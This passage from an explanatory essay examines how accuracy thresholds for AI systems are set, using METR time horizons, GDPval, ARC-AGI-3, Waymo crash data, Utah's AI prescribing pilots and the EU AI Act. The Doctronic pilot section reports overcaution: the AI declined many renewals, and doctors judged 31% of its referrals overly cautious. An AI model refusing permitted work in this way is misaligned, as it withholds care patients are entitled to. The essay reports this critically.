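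They want developers to give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the important design choices, and the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This gives certifiers some idea of what might go wrong, though it is much less than a full explanation of every output. The certifiers should also check that training teaches users the system's limits, and may need to run something like a clinical trial.

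This is a realistic account of how people come to rely on lifts and medicines, but the certifier still has to choose a threshold. A certificate also helps a user only if she knows what it covers. A certificate for finding solid radioactive objects would be of little use to an officer in a laboratory full of contaminated dust.

### People as the standard

The costs *C* and *H* are often hard to estimate, so developers and regulators commonly use human performance as the threshold instead. If hospitals already accept doctors who are wrong in 5% of cases, it seems unreasonable to reject a machine that is wrong in 4%. But the people and the measurements vary greatly between such comparisons. This table includes a well-known one from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It also includes OpenAI's GDPval benchmark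 of professional work, the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games described earlier, and crash statistics from the driverless-taxi company Waymo.

| Comparison | People | Measurement | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity | Time they took on tasks they completed | Length of task, in human time, at which a model should succeed half the time |
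| GDPval | Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average | Whether other professionals preferred the person's work or the AI's | Share of comparisons that the AI won or tied |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public playing a game for the first time | Actions they took to finish each level | How few actions a model needs compared with a strong human player |
| Waymo's crash rates | Ordinary drivers in the same areas | Crashes per mile, mainly from police reports | How much less often Waymo's cars crash |

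None of these results is an accuracy rate. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5's work won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, but graders could prefer the better of two flawed reports, so winning work may still have contained errors. The figure also isn't the share of professionals the model beat. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model whose work was only as good as the professionals' would score above 50% if some comparisons were tied. If two equally good professionals tied a fifth of the time, each would win or tie 60% of comparisons.

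GDPval's win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. Experts who rated the failures of an earlier model, GPT-5, for OpenAI called about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that could cause physical harm. A company replacing its staff would want to know how often the staff made mistakes like that.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a model takes, as well as on whether it finishes each level. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the score for a level was the number of actions taken by the second-best first-time human player, divided by the number the model took, then squared. If the person needed 20 actions and the model needed 40, the model scored (20/40)², or 25%, though it had finished the level. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which it could have done by finishing every level with about 26% more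 actions than the human player. The score therefore doesn't mean that it failed 37.3% of the levels.

TNW admits that it described Astra's near-perfect score, achieved with OpenAI's own features, as human parity. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming" that Astra was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Matching a good player's efficiency at unfamiliar games is impressive, but an employer can infer little from it about how often the model would make mistakes in her accounts.

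Published scores can also be too unstable to compare with a strict threshold. According to TNW, OpenAI's launch post first gave Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. The figure was changed to 2% later that day and has since returned to 4.2%. A customer with a 3% limit would have rejected the model, then accepted it, then rejected it again, though the model may not have changed.

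### What a 12-hour time horizon means

METR times people on software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success based on how long a task takes a human expert. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, which means the curve gives it a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon, from the same curve, is only about 70 minutes.

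The two figures allow a rough estimate of the rest of the curve. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% gives a β of about 0.59. This table extends the curve to stricter requirements.

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human time |
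|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | About 18 minutes |
| 95% | About 5 minutes |
| 99% | About 19 seconds |

The last rows are extrapolated, and the model may well do better on short tasks than they indicate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with a day's work unsupervised. A user could delegate that work if they had an easy way to check the results and were willing to discard half of them.

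GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

METR's estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. It overlaps considerably with GPT-5.2's interval of 3.3 to 13.6 hours, even though, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that fixing one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos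 Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which means they can no longer reliably measure the best models.

### How researchers collect human baselines

A human baseline is the human performance with which a system's score is compared, but some baselines include little measurement. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The human baseline is therefore weakest on the longest tasks, which matter most for comparing the newest models with people.

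For the tasks it timed, METR averaged only the successful people's times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, explains that people received extra pay for speed or success, and that they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. If four people attempted a task and one finished it in six hours, it would count as a six-hour task. A model that succeeded on half its attempts at that task would be more reliable than the people were, though the 50% horizon doesn't show this.

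*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should compare models with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed 50% or 80%. METR has given those rates little emphasis because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Both positions are reasonable, since a fixed percentage ignores how often people fail, but comparing models with poorly motivated people makes the models look better than they should.

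The participants also knew less about each project than someone who had worked on it for years. METR thinks this probably makes its human times too long, and says a two-hour task is better understood as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A model that matches those people might still be much worse than the staff it would replace.

METR is unusually open about these problems, which also affect other evaluations. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models and found shortcomings in how researchers had designed and reported them. Testing only a few people makes a baseline imprecise. If researchers test five doctors whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 6/√5, or about 2.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends more than 7 points either way. An AI that scored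 3 points above those doctors' average might well have scored below the average of another five.

### Better than a person, but wrong about different people

Driverless cars offer some of the best evidence that a machine can do a dangerous job better than people. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025 with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They adjusted for where the cars drove and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

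Deaths are too rare for such a clear result. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/*n* rule. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths, so even having no deaths over that distance would be only weak evidence that driverless cars had a lower death rate.

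The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Suppose such driving makes up 10% of miles but causes half of all serious crashes. The serious crash rate over the other 90% of miles is then 0.5/0.9, or about 56% of the average. A driverless car would need 44% fewer serious crashes per mile than average to match a careful, sober driver. Waymo's estimated reduction of 85% is well above that threshold, but the bottom of its confidence interval is below it.

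An AI that makes fewer mistakes than people overall can still be worse for some of those it serves. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have a rare skin condition. Its doctors make 50 mistakes and an AI makes 10, but all of the AI's mistakes involve those 40 patients.

| | Doctors' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patients with the rare condition | 2 (5%) | 10 (25%) |
| 960 other patients | 48 (5%) | 0 |
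| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |

The AI makes a fifth as many mistakes as the doctors overall, but it is five times as likely as they are to be wrong about someone with the rare condition. Being "better than a doctor" on average therefore gives such a patient no reason to trust it. If the clinic can recognise these patients in advance, its best option, which the averages alone would not reveal, is to send them to the doctors and use the AI for everyone else. That would bring the total down to 2 mistakes.

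The case for using the AI is much stronger if nobody can tell in advance which patients it will misdiagnose. As far as anyone knows before the diagnosis, using the AI lowers every patient's risk of a mistake from 5% to 1%. Some patients would still suffer from mistakes that a doctor would not have made, but others now suffer from doctors' mistakes that the AI would avoid. The remaining worry, raised by Rathkopf and Heinrichs, is that strange errors may be harder to catch or do more damage.

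### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

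Supervision loosens over three stages. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a person. ABC reports that the sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the reviews are weekly. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

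If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of harming none of the first 100 and an 8% chance of harming none of the first 500. Results from the first 100 are also weak evidence of how safe the AI is on its own, because the doctors should stop any prescription they think is dangerous.

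The agreement target also does a fairly poor job of separating systems that meet the standard from those that don't. On 100 prescriptions, a system that doctors would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching the 95% target. The chance is 29% for a system with a long-run rate of 93%, and only 62% for one with a rate of exactly 95%. Doctors who see the AI's proposal first may also accept it too readily, like labellers who check a machine's suggestions. This tendency is known as automation bias.

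The final stage can miss mistakes that nobody complains about. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and five are unsuitable but have no noticeable side effects. The chance that a 10% sample misses all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For mild acne this may be acceptable, since the likely result is a cream that doesn't work.

Utah has set stricter targets for a riskier job. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion may use AI to renew existing prescriptions for drugs such as antidepressants. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000. These targets fit Schmidt and Blatt's view that thresholds should rise with the stakes, and they might also be stricter because renewing a prescription is usually easier than choosing a new treatment.

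Doctors may not agree with each other often enough for such targets to make sense. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of another pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The company's own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When they asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, so the second doctor disagreed with the first in about 6% of them. An AI that always gave the second doctor's answer would have missed a target of 98% agreement with the first.

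The 97% also favors the AI, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83%. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would save patients trouble but might also let more bad renewals through, and the agreement rate can't be used to decide how many unnecessary referrals would have to be avoided to justify one more bad renewal.

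The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it about this pilot, and recommended suspending it immediately. The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A doctor who checks only whether each renewal is reasonable could miss that harm. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly. They have since set up a joint working group with the board and started an independent review of the results.

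These pilots do not certify the AI systems involved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, says that Utah does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI, and it forbids advertising that implies otherwise. Nolla also cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's outputs, so it has a reason to be careful and a patient who is harmed can sue it.

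### What official rules require

Utah's numerical targets are unusual. The main American and European frameworks call for developers to measure accuracy but do not set a threshold. NIST's risk framework is voluntary, and it lists validity and reliability as characteristics of trustworthiness alongside safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. It recommends realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and accuracy measures that take account of people and AI working together, much as Schmidt and Blatt propose. It does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

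Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover, where appropriate, performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. A clinic could then learn that a tool performs much worse for patients with a rare condition. The Act sets no minimum percentage, which is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but this leaves providers and the bodies that assess them to decide what is "appropriate".

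An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.
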